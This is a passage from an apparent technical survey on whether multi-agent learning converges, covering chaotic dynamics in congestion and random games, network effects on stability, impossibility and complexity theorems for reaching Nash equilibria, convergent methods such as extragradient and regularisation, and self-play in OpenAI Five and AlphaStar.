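When the roads are equal, the dynamics never become more complicated than a two-step cycle. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for every a above 8, the dynamics end up on that cycle from all starting points except a countable set, from which they land exactly on the equilibrium.

If one road is better, so that b isn't 1/2, learning becomes chaotic once a is large enough. At b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a ≈ 9.5. As a increases further, the share settles into a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and then becomes chaotic. The proof shows that a three-day cycle exists. For a continuous update of a single number, such a cycle guarantees cycles of every other length. It also guarantees Li–Yorke chaos, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths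 from any two keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating.

Li–Yorke chaos guarantees irregular behavior only for some starting points, and most of the others may still settle into a regular cycle. Chotibut and colleagues found that stable cycles of various lengths appear and disappear as demand grows. A developer who wants to know what a typical run will do needs simulations as well as the theorem.

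Letting the agents adjust their own learning rates doesn't necessarily stabilize the dynamics. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2023), agents keep a running average of the difference in cost between the two routes. They take small steps when one route has been clearly better, and large steps when the two look alike. Large populations still show Li–Yorke chaos. This happens because the log-odds stay bounded. The sum of the weighted cost differences must then stay bounded too, so their average shrinks to zero. The two routes therefore look alike in the long run, and the agents take their largest steps. The theorem assumes that learning rates stay above a fixed positive minimum, so it doesn't cover rates that decay to zero.

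However, a decaying rate does not always prevent instability. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if the population grows while the rate shrinks, *a* can stay above the threshold indefinitely. Even a fixed population, if it is very large, can spend a long time in the chaotic regime before the rate becomes small enough.

The same mechanism appears outside traffic. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study agents whose predictions change what they are trying to predict, as when a forecast of congestion sends drivers elsewhere. Each agent fits a linear model, and the true outcome shifts against the predictions by an amount that depends on each agent's influence. For hedge funds predicting a price, influence would be their capital. Learning converges when the learning rates are small enough relative to the agents' influence. But for any fixed learning rate, it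 can become chaotic once the total influence is large enough, even with only two input features. In simulations, both convergence and chaos also occurred when the agents had only noisy estimates of their gradients.

This chaos result also holds for a single agent with enough influence. Adding agents increases the total influence, but so does making one agent more powerful. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to stability unless we also know how strongly each one affects the others.

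### Random games with more players

The traffic game has a special structure, so it can't show how common instability is. Another approach is to generate games at random and see how the learning dynamics behave in them.

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) drew the payoffs for two players with 50 actions each from a normal distribution. They varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs, Γ, from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated) and above. The players learned by a rule that economists have fitted to human behaviour in experiments. Each player keeps a score for every action. In each round, the player reduces every score by a fixed fraction, called the memory loss, and adds the payoff that action would have earned against the opponent's current policy. Players choose actions with higher scores more often, and a parameter called the intensity of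 choice sets how strongly they favour those actions.

Learning settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. It cycled or became chaotic when payoffs were nearly unrelated and memories were long. In the most complicated runs, an action could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become likely. Galla and Farmer argue that such chaos has too many dimensions for a player to forecast from past data by any method. They conjecture that some games are therefore unlearnable by any algorithm that relies on experience. This conjecture goes well beyond their simulations, which used one family of learning rules.

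Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the experiment to two, three, four and five players. For each combination of memory loss and Γ, they ran learning from 500 random starting points and recorded how often it reached a single stable point. The region where learning failed to reach one grew with each added player. In zero-sum games, learning with two players settles at any memory loss above zero, but with three or more players, a range of memory losses leads to chaos.

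They also calculated where the boundary lies when the number of actions is very large. For unrelated payoffs and p players, learning is stable only if

$$\frac{\text{memory loss}}{\text{intensity of choice}} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where e ≈ 2.72. The right-hand side is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16 for 100. With the intensity of 0.05 used in the simulations, two players would have to forget about 8% of their accumulated scores every round, and five players about 16%. For large p, the unstable part of the parameter space between Γ = −1 and Γ = 0 grows in proportion to the same square root. Quadrupling the number of players therefore roughly doubles it.

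Sanders and colleagues state that most of the complicated behaviour in competitive games was chaotic, but they chose not to present the Lyapunov exponents behind this claim. Their maps show how often learning converged but do not give the rate of chaos for each number of players. In cooperative games where players have long memories, learning usually stops at one of many stable points, and adding players widens the range of settings where this happens. Adding members to a team with shared goals may therefore make it harder to predict where training will stop, without preventing it from stopping.

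The simulations alone don't isolate the effect of the number of players. A game with ten players and ten actions each needs 100 billion payoffs, so the researchers had to cut the number of actions per player from 50 with two players to 12, 6 and 4 as they added more players. The calculation avoids this problem, but it matches the simulations less well when there are only four actions. A more basic limitation is that the games are random, while real tasks such as traffic, trading and teamwork have regularities that could make learning either much more stable or less stable.

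Chaos also does not require many players, as the rock-paper-scissors simulations showed. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that two players with two actions each can be enough.

### When neighbours matter more than numbers

In the games Sanders and colleagues studied, every player's payoff depends on what every other player does. In most large systems, an agent's payoff depends on only some of the others. A delivery robot, for example, has to avoid the robots nearby but can ignore those across the city. If agents interact only with a few neighbours, adding more elsewhere needn't make learning less stable.

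Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, proved this for a continuous-time version of Q-learning. Each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours and receives the sum of the payoffs. An exploration rate T controls how random its choices are. At T = 0 it would always pick the action with the highest estimated value, and at very high T it would choose almost uniformly. Learning converges to a unique equilibrium if every agent has

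$$T > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\,d_{\max}$$

where d_max is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. The number δ measures how far the two-player games are from zero-sum, and is zero when they are exactly zero-sum. The total number of agents doesn't appear.

In the version of Shapley's game that the researchers tested, δ is 2, so the condition is that T exceeds the number of neighbours. On a ring, where every agent has two neighbours, T > 2 is enough for 15 agents or 15,000. In a fully connected network, the guarantee requires T > 14 for 15 agents and T > 99 for 100. These are sufficient conditions, so learning may also settle at lower values of T. In the researchers' measurements, the lowest T at which learning settled stayed flat on a ring as agents were added, but rose linearly with the number of agents in a fully connected network.

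Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, used the same methods as Sanders and colleagues to study when learning becomes unstable in a typical random network game. They again found that the boundary depends on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the total number of agents. In a fully connected network these numbers differ only by one, so the result agrees with that of Sanders and colleagues. When 50 agents played a variant of rock-paper-scissors, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for learning to settle on a ring, while a fully connected network needed a much higher rate. The test only checks whether a run settled within its 75,000 steps, so some of the runs that didn't may have been slow rather than chaotic.

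A star network, in which one hub interacts with every other agent, falls between a ring and a fully connected network. An orchestrator with 100 subagents has this shape. The condition above would give no benefit, because the hub has 100 neighbours. However, Hussain and colleagues later proved a stronger result for networks in which every pair plays the same game. It replaces d_max with a different measure of the network, which for a star equals the square root of the number of spokes. With 100 spokes and δ = 2, the required rate falls from 100 to 10. The theorem shows that a system's layout can matter as much as its size, although it covers only small payoff tables and doesn't apply directly to language models.

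Extra neighbours have an effect partly because they make an agent's total rewards larger. An agent with 14 neighbours adds up 14 payoffs, so the same exploration rate makes its choices less random. If each agent received the average payoff instead of the sum, δ would shrink by the same factor as d_max grows, and the sufficient condition would no longer depend on the number of neighbours. But scale isn't the whole explanation, because Sanders and colleagues kept the typical size of expected payoffs roughly constant as they added players, and the unstable region still grew.

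More exploration also has a drawback, because the agents settle on policies that still sometimes choose inferior actions. The higher T is, the further these policies can be from a Nash equilibrium.

### Noise is a separate problem

All the calculations so far assume that agents know exactly what each action would earn. In practice, agents estimate this from samples, and the estimates can get worse as agents are added.

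Lowe and colleagues illustrated this in 2017 with a cooperative example. Suppose N agents each choose one of two buttons, and all of them receive a reward of 1 if everyone presses the correct one and 0 otherwise. At the start, each agent chooses by coin flip. A round with no reward produces no policy-gradient update. The chance that a single sampled gradient points in the right direction is therefore

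$$0.5^N$$

This is one in four for two agents, about one in 1,000 for ten and about one in a million for 20.

The example is extreme because its reward is all or nothing. Suppose instead that the reward is the number of agents who press the correct button, and that each agent subtracts the average reward before it updates. The other agents' choices then act as random noise, whose variance is N−1 times the square of the signal. Twenty agents need about 19 times as many samples as two for the same precision, which is a large increase but far short of a million. How much the noise grows as agents are added depends on how the reward divides credit among them.

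Noise and overshooting have different remedies. Larger batches of experience reduce noise, but they would not help the 20 drivers, who already know the journey times exactly. Smaller learning rates help with both problems but slow training. The two problems can look alike to an observer, because random errors can keep pushing a system around an equilibrium that it would otherwise reach.

### Measurements on neural networks

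This makes stability hard to measure in real training runs. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) tried to measure it in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learn by deep Q-learning, each with its own network. They trained two agents in four small matrix games and three agents in Simple Spread, where the agents have to cover different landmarks without colliding. For each game, they estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent and the correlation dimension. The correlation dimension is about 0 for a fixed point, about 1 for a simple cycle, and usually a non-integer above 1 for chaos. The table gives their results over eight random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

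| Environment | Agents | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | about 0 | 0.438 ± 0.042 |
| Matching pennies | 2 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 1.154 ± 0.075 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | about 0 | 0.628 ± 0.050 |
| Chicken | 2 | about 0 | 0.760 ± 0.034 |
| Simple Spread | 3 | about 0 | 0.441 ± 0.064 |

Only matching pennies, the one zero-sum game, stands out. Its positive exponent and dimension above 1 suggest chaos by the criteria of Rudd-Jones and colleagues, but they describe its behaviour as cyclical, which is probably the safer reading. Their method finds moments in training when the weights were nearly the same and tracks how quickly the runs separate afterwards, and random sampling in training will separate them too. When exploration fell to zero by the end of training, matching pennies settled at a fixed point, whereas a small amount of remaining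 exploration kept it cycling. The theory of Q-learning above would suggest the opposite, but the two kinds of exploration differ. In the experiment, agents chose at random a fixed fraction of the time, regardless of how bad the action was.

The Simple Spread row needs some caution because the preprint *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) gives the same exponent and dimension for Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The paper's two versions also don't test whether adding agents matters, since neither changes the number of agents within a game.

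Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of agents from 2 to 288. The agents learned to reach a single goal on square grids, in 19 combinations of grid size and crowding with 50 random seeds each. Coordination was best on small, sparsely populated grids and fell towards zero as the grids became larger or more crowded. Yamaguchi measures instability by how much the errors in the agents' value estimates vary, and this variation also increased.

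These results fit the idea that more agents make learning less stable, but much of the pattern has simpler explanations. Success required every agent to reach the goal. If each agent had an independent 95% chance of arriving, a pair would both arrive about 90% of the time, but a group of 100 would all arrive less than 1% of the time. Crowded grids also have more traffic jams, and large ones take longer to explore. The agents also shared one network, so they weren't separate learners in the sense of the theorems.

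Yamaguchi's strongest evidence is a test that removed the label identifying which agent the network was controlling. Without the label, the value errors stayed low at every density. Yamaguchi concludes that changes in the other agents' behaviour had caused the instability, and that making the agents identical cancelled out those changes. But identical agents also change their policies as they learn, so each one still faces a changing environment. The test does show that the instability depends on the agents being able to behave differently from one another.

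*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in team games, where errors in individual agents' value estimates accumulated as teams grew. Limiting the size of the value updates stabilised training in scenarios labelled 8v9 and 10v11, but it wasn't enough for a version of the algorithm that didn't model the other agents.

### What carries over from small games

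The overshooting argument doesn't require a payoff table, so in principle it also applies to neural networks. With many weights, the slope becomes a matrix of derivatives of the whole update, and a small disturbance grows if that matrix has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in magnitude.

The numerical thresholds don't apply to neural training. It commonly uses optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so rewards that grow with the number of agents needn't produce larger steps. Neural agents also see different things, learn from different samples and may not all react in the same direction at the same time, whereas the drivers do. That could weaken the overshoot considerably. Copies of one network trained on a shared signal are more like the drivers, so I expect the danger to be greater for them, though none of these experiments tests this.

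The comparison between rings and fully connected networks is also untested for neural policies. A fair test would add agents while keeping task difficulty, reward size and the number of neighbours fixed, and then increase the number of neighbours separately. Neither the grid experiment nor the team games did this. Experiments with already trained language models can't substitute for it, because their weights don't change. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a group's output generally becomes less consistent as the group grows. At very large sizes, the output sometimes becomes more consistent again because the group fails every time.

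## Can a better learning algorithm guarantee that training settles?

A developer can make almost any training run stop moving by shrinking the learning rate to zero fast enough, but the run may stop away from the equilibrium, as in matching pennies. It is much harder to design a learning rule that brings agents to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Researchers have looked for more than seventy years, and nobody has found one whose steps are practical to compute. Several theorems help explain why.

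### Learners that use only their own rewards

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no learning rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent's update ignores the other agents' rewards. They call such rules uncoupled, even if agents observe one another's actions. Independent policy-gradient learning, replicator dynamics and fictitious play are all uncoupled.

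The theorem assumes that learning is smooth and deterministic and depends only on the current policies, and it requires small disturbances near the equilibrium to die away exponentially. It doesn't require the agents to be rational, or even to try to improve their payoffs.

One of their proofs uses James Jordan's three-player game. Each player has two actions and wants to choose a different one from the next player, with player 3 trying to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. If player 3's reward for succeeding with one of its actions rises from 1 to about 1.08, player 3 is indifferent only when player 1 chooses that action 52% of the time, so the equilibrium moves to (0.52, 0.5, 0.5).

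A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave player 1's probability unchanged at that point. Player 1's update doesn't depend on player 3's rewards, so the rule must also leave that probability unchanged there in the original game, where the point is not an equilibrium. The same argument works for any probability near 0.5, so the rule doesn't move player 1 back towards 0.5 while the others are at 0.5. The same is true of players 2 and 3.

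Every diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives of this motion is therefore zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. But for disturbances to die away, every eigenvalue would need a negative real part, which would make the sum negative. The supposed rule therefore cannot exist.

The proof relies on player 1 being unable to infer player 3's rewards from its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can infer the opponent's rewards because they are the negative of its own. Hart and Mas-Colell accordingly note that some uncoupled rules converge in zero-sum games and certain other special families of games.

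Giving the agents memory weakens the result but doesn't remove it. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) points out that the theorem depends on learning being both uncoupled and free of extra internal variables. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, added such variables to gradient learning. For any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, they found a rule that reaches that equilibrium from nearby starting points. But each of these rules fails in some other game.

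Random experimentation also helps training settle. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that if a game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises its actions, agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach one with probability 1. But these procedures search blindly, which scales badly because even ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions.

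A laboratory that trains all the agents knows every agent's reward, so it doesn't have to use uncoupled learning. The next two results apply to such a laboratory too.

### A game with a ring of equilibria

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allow the agents to know everything about the game. They assume that learning is deterministic and continuous, depends only on the current policies, and leaves the policies unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. Their definition of convergence requires a quantity that falls along every path outside the equilibria, much as a loss falls in ordinary training, and that has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

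They found a game with two players and three actions each in which no learning rule meets these conditions. The game's equilibria form a closed ring in the four-dimensional space of policies, which has no holes. If a rule met the conditions, it would continuously shrink the whole space into a thin tube around the ring. But like the ring, the tube has a hole in the middle, and no continuous motion of this kind can turn a region without holes into one with a hole.

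The ring exists only because of exact coincidences among the payoffs, and a typical small change to them leaves a finite number of separate equilibria. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge, by computing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it.

They also extended the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. This version covers a whole region of games, so it doesn't depend on a coincidence in the payoffs, but it assumes that learning stops at every approximate equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, a preprint of the work (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), shows that the result holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Neither version covers learning rules that involve chance.

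*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, shows that the theorem holds only for the strictest definition of convergence. Under weaker but still reasonable definitions, moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium converges in every game. The remaining obstacle is finding that equilibrium in the first place.

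### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. A typical PPAD problem is like finding a dead end in a maze of 2ⁿ rooms, where each room has at most one door in and one door out. A short program computes where any door leads. If we start in a room with a door out but none in, following the doors must lead to a dead end. But with n = 100, the walk could take about 10³⁰ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

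The proof turns any such maze into a game. It first encodes the maze as a continuous function on a cube, so that points the function barely moves mark dead ends. It then builds a game whose players compute that function through their probabilities of choosing "go". Suitable payoffs can force one player's probability to equal, for example, the product of two other players' probabilities. With enough players, the game can compute the whole function, so finding an equilibrium also finds a dead end in the maze. Other researchers soon extended the result to two-player games and to approximate equilibria.

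The difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium limits how fast learning can be. If a learning rule could reach a Nash equilibrium of every game in a reasonable number of steps that each took little computation, we could solve every PPAD problem quickly by simulating the rule. Most researchers think that is impossible, although nobody has proved it.

There might still be a slow rule that takes an enormous number of steps, each easy to compute. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even such a rule is impossible unless all PPAD problems are easy. They proved the conjecture for rules that move straight towards an equilibrium. One step of such a rule gives a line that contains an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium on a known line is easy, so computing the step must be about as hard as finding the equilibrium. They proved a similar result for any convergent rule with an easily computed measure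 of progress. The general conjecture is open, and they give reasons why the usual style of proof probably can't settle it.

These hardness results concern the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee that covers every game but not success in a particular one. Linear programming can efficiently find equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, and the games that arise in training may be much easier than the worst case.

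### What low regret guarantees

A less ambitious goal is available to any number of agents in any game with finitely many actions. Suppose the agents play T rounds, with joint action aᵗ in round t. Agent i's average regret for action k, the extra it would have earned per round by always playing k, is

$$R_{i,k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,u_i(k,\,a^t_{-i}) - u_i(a^t)\,\Big]$$

Let z be the record of play, which gives the share of rounds in which each joint action occurred. If we group identical rounds together, the sum becomes an average over z:

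$$R_{i,k} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim z}\big[u_i(k,\,a_{-i})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim z}\big[u_i(a)\big]$$

Suppose every agent's positive regret goes to zero as T grows. In the limit, the first term is then no larger than the second for every agent and action, so no agent could gain by committing to one fixed action. Play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result.

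Each agent can remove its regret using only its own rewards, whatever the others do. This doesn't contradict the theorem on uncoupled learning, because the joint distribution of actions, z, can include coordination between agents, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each agent randomises independently. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that coordination must be present in either the learning rule or the kind of equilibrium it reaches.

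The guarantee is weak, however, because such an equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are always worse than some alternative. An example adapted from *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows this with the two cars, which earn +1 for matching lanes and −1 otherwise. Suppose each car can also sound its horn, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 and has no other effect, so sounding it is always a mistake. If the cars alternate between both going left and both going right, and sound their horns every round, each earns 0.9 per round. A car that had always chosen the same lane and stayed silent would have matched the other only half the time and averaged 0. Neither car therefore has any regret, even though both play a strictly dominated action in every round.

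Many no-regret algorithms do better than this minimum. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk studied a large class that includes regret matching, where an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's positive regret. These algorithms abandon strictly dominated actions. But in Shapley's game, the average policies of two such learners approach either the equilibrium or the six-sided cycle, so low regret doesn't guarantee that even the average policies settle.

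A more direct negative result applies to current policies. According to the 2022 preprint by Milionis and colleagues, Flokas and colleagues showed that "follow the regularised leader" methods can't make an equilibrium stable if any player randomises in it. This holds in practically all games, despite the methods' excellent regret guarantees.

### Games with a shared potential

Learning is much more stable when one function, Φ, captures every agent's incentives. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its policy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. In a common-interest game, Φ is the shared reward.

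The two-road example shows how this works when agents compete. Suppose 12 of the 20 drivers are on one road and 8 are on the other. A driver who switches to the emptier road cuts the trip from 6 minutes to 4.5, and Φ rises by 1.5. A second driver saves half a minute by switching, which leaves 10 drivers on each road, and nobody else can gain. In any potential game with finitely many actions, if agents take turns switching to better actions, Φ rises every time, so they can never return to an earlier combination of actions and must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

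When all the agents update at once, they need small enough learning rates, or they can keep overshooting as the 20 drivers did. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that their class of no-regret algorithms also leads the average policies to equilibria in two-player potential games.

A Markov game may not be a potential game even if the immediate rewards in every state form one, because the agents' actions also affect which state comes next, and the agents may prefer different states. Common-interest Markov games don't have this problem because the agents share the entire return. But the potential function Φ can still have several peaks, so learning may stop at a poor one.

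### Turning the outward spiral inward

In two-player zero-sum games, a small change to the gradient step stops the cycling. Plain gradient steps on f = xy spiral outwards because each player responds to where its opponent is now, even though the opponent is about to move. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure the slopes there, then return to their starting point and use those slopes to take the real step.

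The trial step from (x, y) leads to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The mismatcher's slope there is y + ηx and the matcher's is x − ηy, so the real step is

$$x' = x - \eta y - \eta^2 x, \qquad y' = y + \eta x - \eta^2 y$$

The last term in each equation is new. It pulls x and y towards zero. The cross terms in the squared distance cancel as before, which leaves

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4)\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

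The factor, which was 1 + η² for plain gradient steps, is now below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1, so the players spiral inwards. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium falls to 61% of its original value after 100 steps and to 0.7% after 1,000.

The extragradient method needs two slope measurements per step. Optimistic gradient methods need only one, because each player predicts the next slope as twice the current slope minus the previous one. For η = 0.1, this also reduces the squared distance by about 1% per step.

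These methods bring the current policies to equilibrium, not just the averages, which is called last-iterate convergence. The speed of convergence depends heavily on what the agents can observe. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) collects the known rates, and the last column of the table shows what they imply, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| What each agent learns from | How the error shrinks with time t | Time needed for a tenfold smaller error |
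|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, zero-sum payoff table | exponentially | a fixed number of extra steps |
| Exact gradients, smooth monotone game | 1/t | 10 times as long |
| Unknown payoff table, opponent's actions hidden, 2023 result | 1/t^(1/8) | 100 million times as long |
| The same, 2025 result | 1/t^(1/5) | 100,000 times as long |
| The same, 2026 result | 1/t^(1/4) | 10,000 times as long |

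Monotone games are a wider class in which the symmetric part of the Jacobian never pushes policies apart. For extragradient on matching pennies with η = 0.1, the "fixed number of extra steps" in the first row is about 460.

The rates for hidden actions apply more closely to reinforcement learners, which see only the rewards of the actions they try. These rates have improved quickly since 2023, but one more digit of accuracy still takes 10,000 times as much experience. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reaches the same t^(−1/4) rate when players choose from a continuous range of actions instead of a finite list.

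Even with exact gradients, nobody fully understands the best achievable convergence rate for two-player zero-sum games, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026). *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends exponential convergence to harmonic games, a class of games of conflict that includes matching pennies and some games with more than two players.

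### Pulling policies towards a reference

Regularised methods stop the cycling by penalising policies that stray from a reference policy. In matching pennies, let the reference be (x₀, y₀), and let τ be the strength of the penalty. The mismatcher now minimises xy + (τ/2)(x − x₀)², and the matcher maximises xy − (τ/2)(y − y₀)². Learning settles if the steps are small enough, but generally in the wrong place. Setting both slopes to zero gives a point whose distance from the true equilibrium is

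$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\;\times\;\text{the reference's distance}$$

With τ = 0.1 and a reference at distance 0.5, the players settle at a distance of about 0.05.

A weaker penalty brings them closer but slows learning. With the best step size, the squared distance to the resting point shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ² per step. Halving the distance takes about 140 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 13,900 at τ = 0.01. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps for each halving.

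Keeping the penalty but moving the reference removes most of this distance. Once the players have settled at a distance of 0.05, that point becomes the new reference, and the next round of learning settles at about 0.005. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, trains a neural network with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. The 2022 preprint by Milionis and colleagues lists an earlier version of this method among those that provably converge in zero-sum games. The proof applies to the exact dynamics and doesn't guarantee that a large network will follow them.

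Magnetic mirror descent builds the same idea into each update. The agent improves its payoff subject to two penalties, one for moving away from its current policy and one for moving away from a reference policy called the magnet. With a fixed magnet, the algorithm converges to an equilibrium of the game that includes the magnet penalty. To reach an equilibrium of the original game, the developer has to reduce that penalty or move the magnet during training.

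### Mixed motives and neural networks

None of these results guarantees that many neural-network agents with mixed motives will reach a Nash equilibrium. The guarantees for optimistic and extragradient methods depend on each payoff being a well-behaved function of what the players adjust. In matching pennies, for example, each player's payoff is linear in its own probability. A neural network's payoff is a complicated function of its weights, so the proofs can fail even in a two-player zero-sum game. The 2022 preprint by Milionis and colleagues cites several negative results for games of this kind, including Alistair Letcher's 2021 paper on the impossibility of global convergence with several losses.

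If every agent maximises the same return, their networks are in effect one large network with one objective, and small enough steps along the exact gradient can't reduce that return. Training can still end at a point where some agent could do better with a very different policy. Once the agents' rewards differ, this argument no longer applies unless the game has a potential function.

Regularisation can guarantee that training settles in some mixed-motive games, but it can do so largely by making agents respond much less to their rewards. For 100 fully connected agents in Hussain and colleagues' version of Shapley's game, their condition for Q-learning guarantees settling only if the exploration rate is above 99. If each pairwise payoff lies between 0 and 1, an agent's total payoffs for two actions can differ by at most 99. At that exploration rate, the agent would therefore choose an action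 that wins against all 99 neighbours less than 2.8 times as often as one that always loses.

Regret guarantees can hold in games with mixed motives and any number of agents. But the algorithms behind them keep a score for every action, and ordinary policy-gradient training of a neural network doesn't generally guarantee low regret. Even if it did, we could infer little about the agents' behaviour from that, as the example of the cars with horns shows.

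Without a guarantee, developers can still test the policies a run produces. They can freeze all the agents except one and train that one further, or train a fresh replacement for it. If the trained agent gets much more reward than before, the run's policies are not close to an equilibrium. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that they are close, because the training may have missed a better response.

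## What happened when reinforcement learning was scaled up in competitive games?

In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league in StarCraft II. Both programs had learned largely by playing against versions of themselves. No theorem guaranteed that training would settle in either game, and both projects had to choose the agents' training opponents carefully. Researchers later found serious weaknesses in other superhuman self-play agents.

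### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how copies of one neural network with about 159 million weights controlled all five heroes on a team. In a typical 45-minute game, each copy made about 20,000 decisions, choosing from thousands of possible actions each time.

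The latest policy played against itself in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%. An agent that only plays against its current copy can lose the ability to beat strategies that the copy no longer uses.

The heroes also had to learn to work as a team. OpenAI gave each hero points for things that usually help to win, such as earning gold, and blended these with the team's average. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average over its team, the hero's final reward is

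$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Berner and colleagues call the weight τ "team spirit". At τ = 0, each hero learns only from its own points, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward. If one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing, then at τ = 0.3 that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2.

OpenAI wanted the heroes to win as a team, which calls for a fully shared reward (τ = 1). But such a reward is noisy, as in Lowe and colleagues' example of agents pressing buttons. OpenAI started τ at 0.3 and raised it during training, so that the heroes could first learn basic skills from a clearer signal. It also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, which made the game zero-sum between the teams.

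The run lasted ten months and used up to 1,536 GPUs to compute updates. Each update used as many as three million time steps of play. Fresh data was very important. In an early version of the system, some data was hours old by the time the network learned from it, and the updates were often useless or harmful. Even a delay of a few minutes slowed learning considerably. This may be partly because opponents had changed since the data was collected, but policy-gradient methods also need fresh data when there is only one agent.

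In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, in matches limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it 42 times in total. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%.

OpenAI also trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of the training system. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for the first agent, which had beaten the champions. The second agent won over 98% of its games against the first. A policy can therefore be better than any human team and still be very far from an equilibrium.

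OpenAI Five used a large amount of training, but only one set of weights was learning, even though ten heroes play in each game. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work in other games, but they limit that prediction to zero-sum games between two teams.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a two-player war game. Each player chooses one of three races with different units and builds an economy and an army at the same time. Many of the game's strategies counter one another in cycles, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that self-play can go around these cycles indefinitely. An agent that keeps learning to beat its latest version can end up back at the strategy it started with.

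The researchers compared several ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the game. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 reached by a mixture of self-play and past opponents. The ratings didn't reflect a larger difference in how well agents played against their own past versions. Each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46% for self-play and 71% for the mixture.

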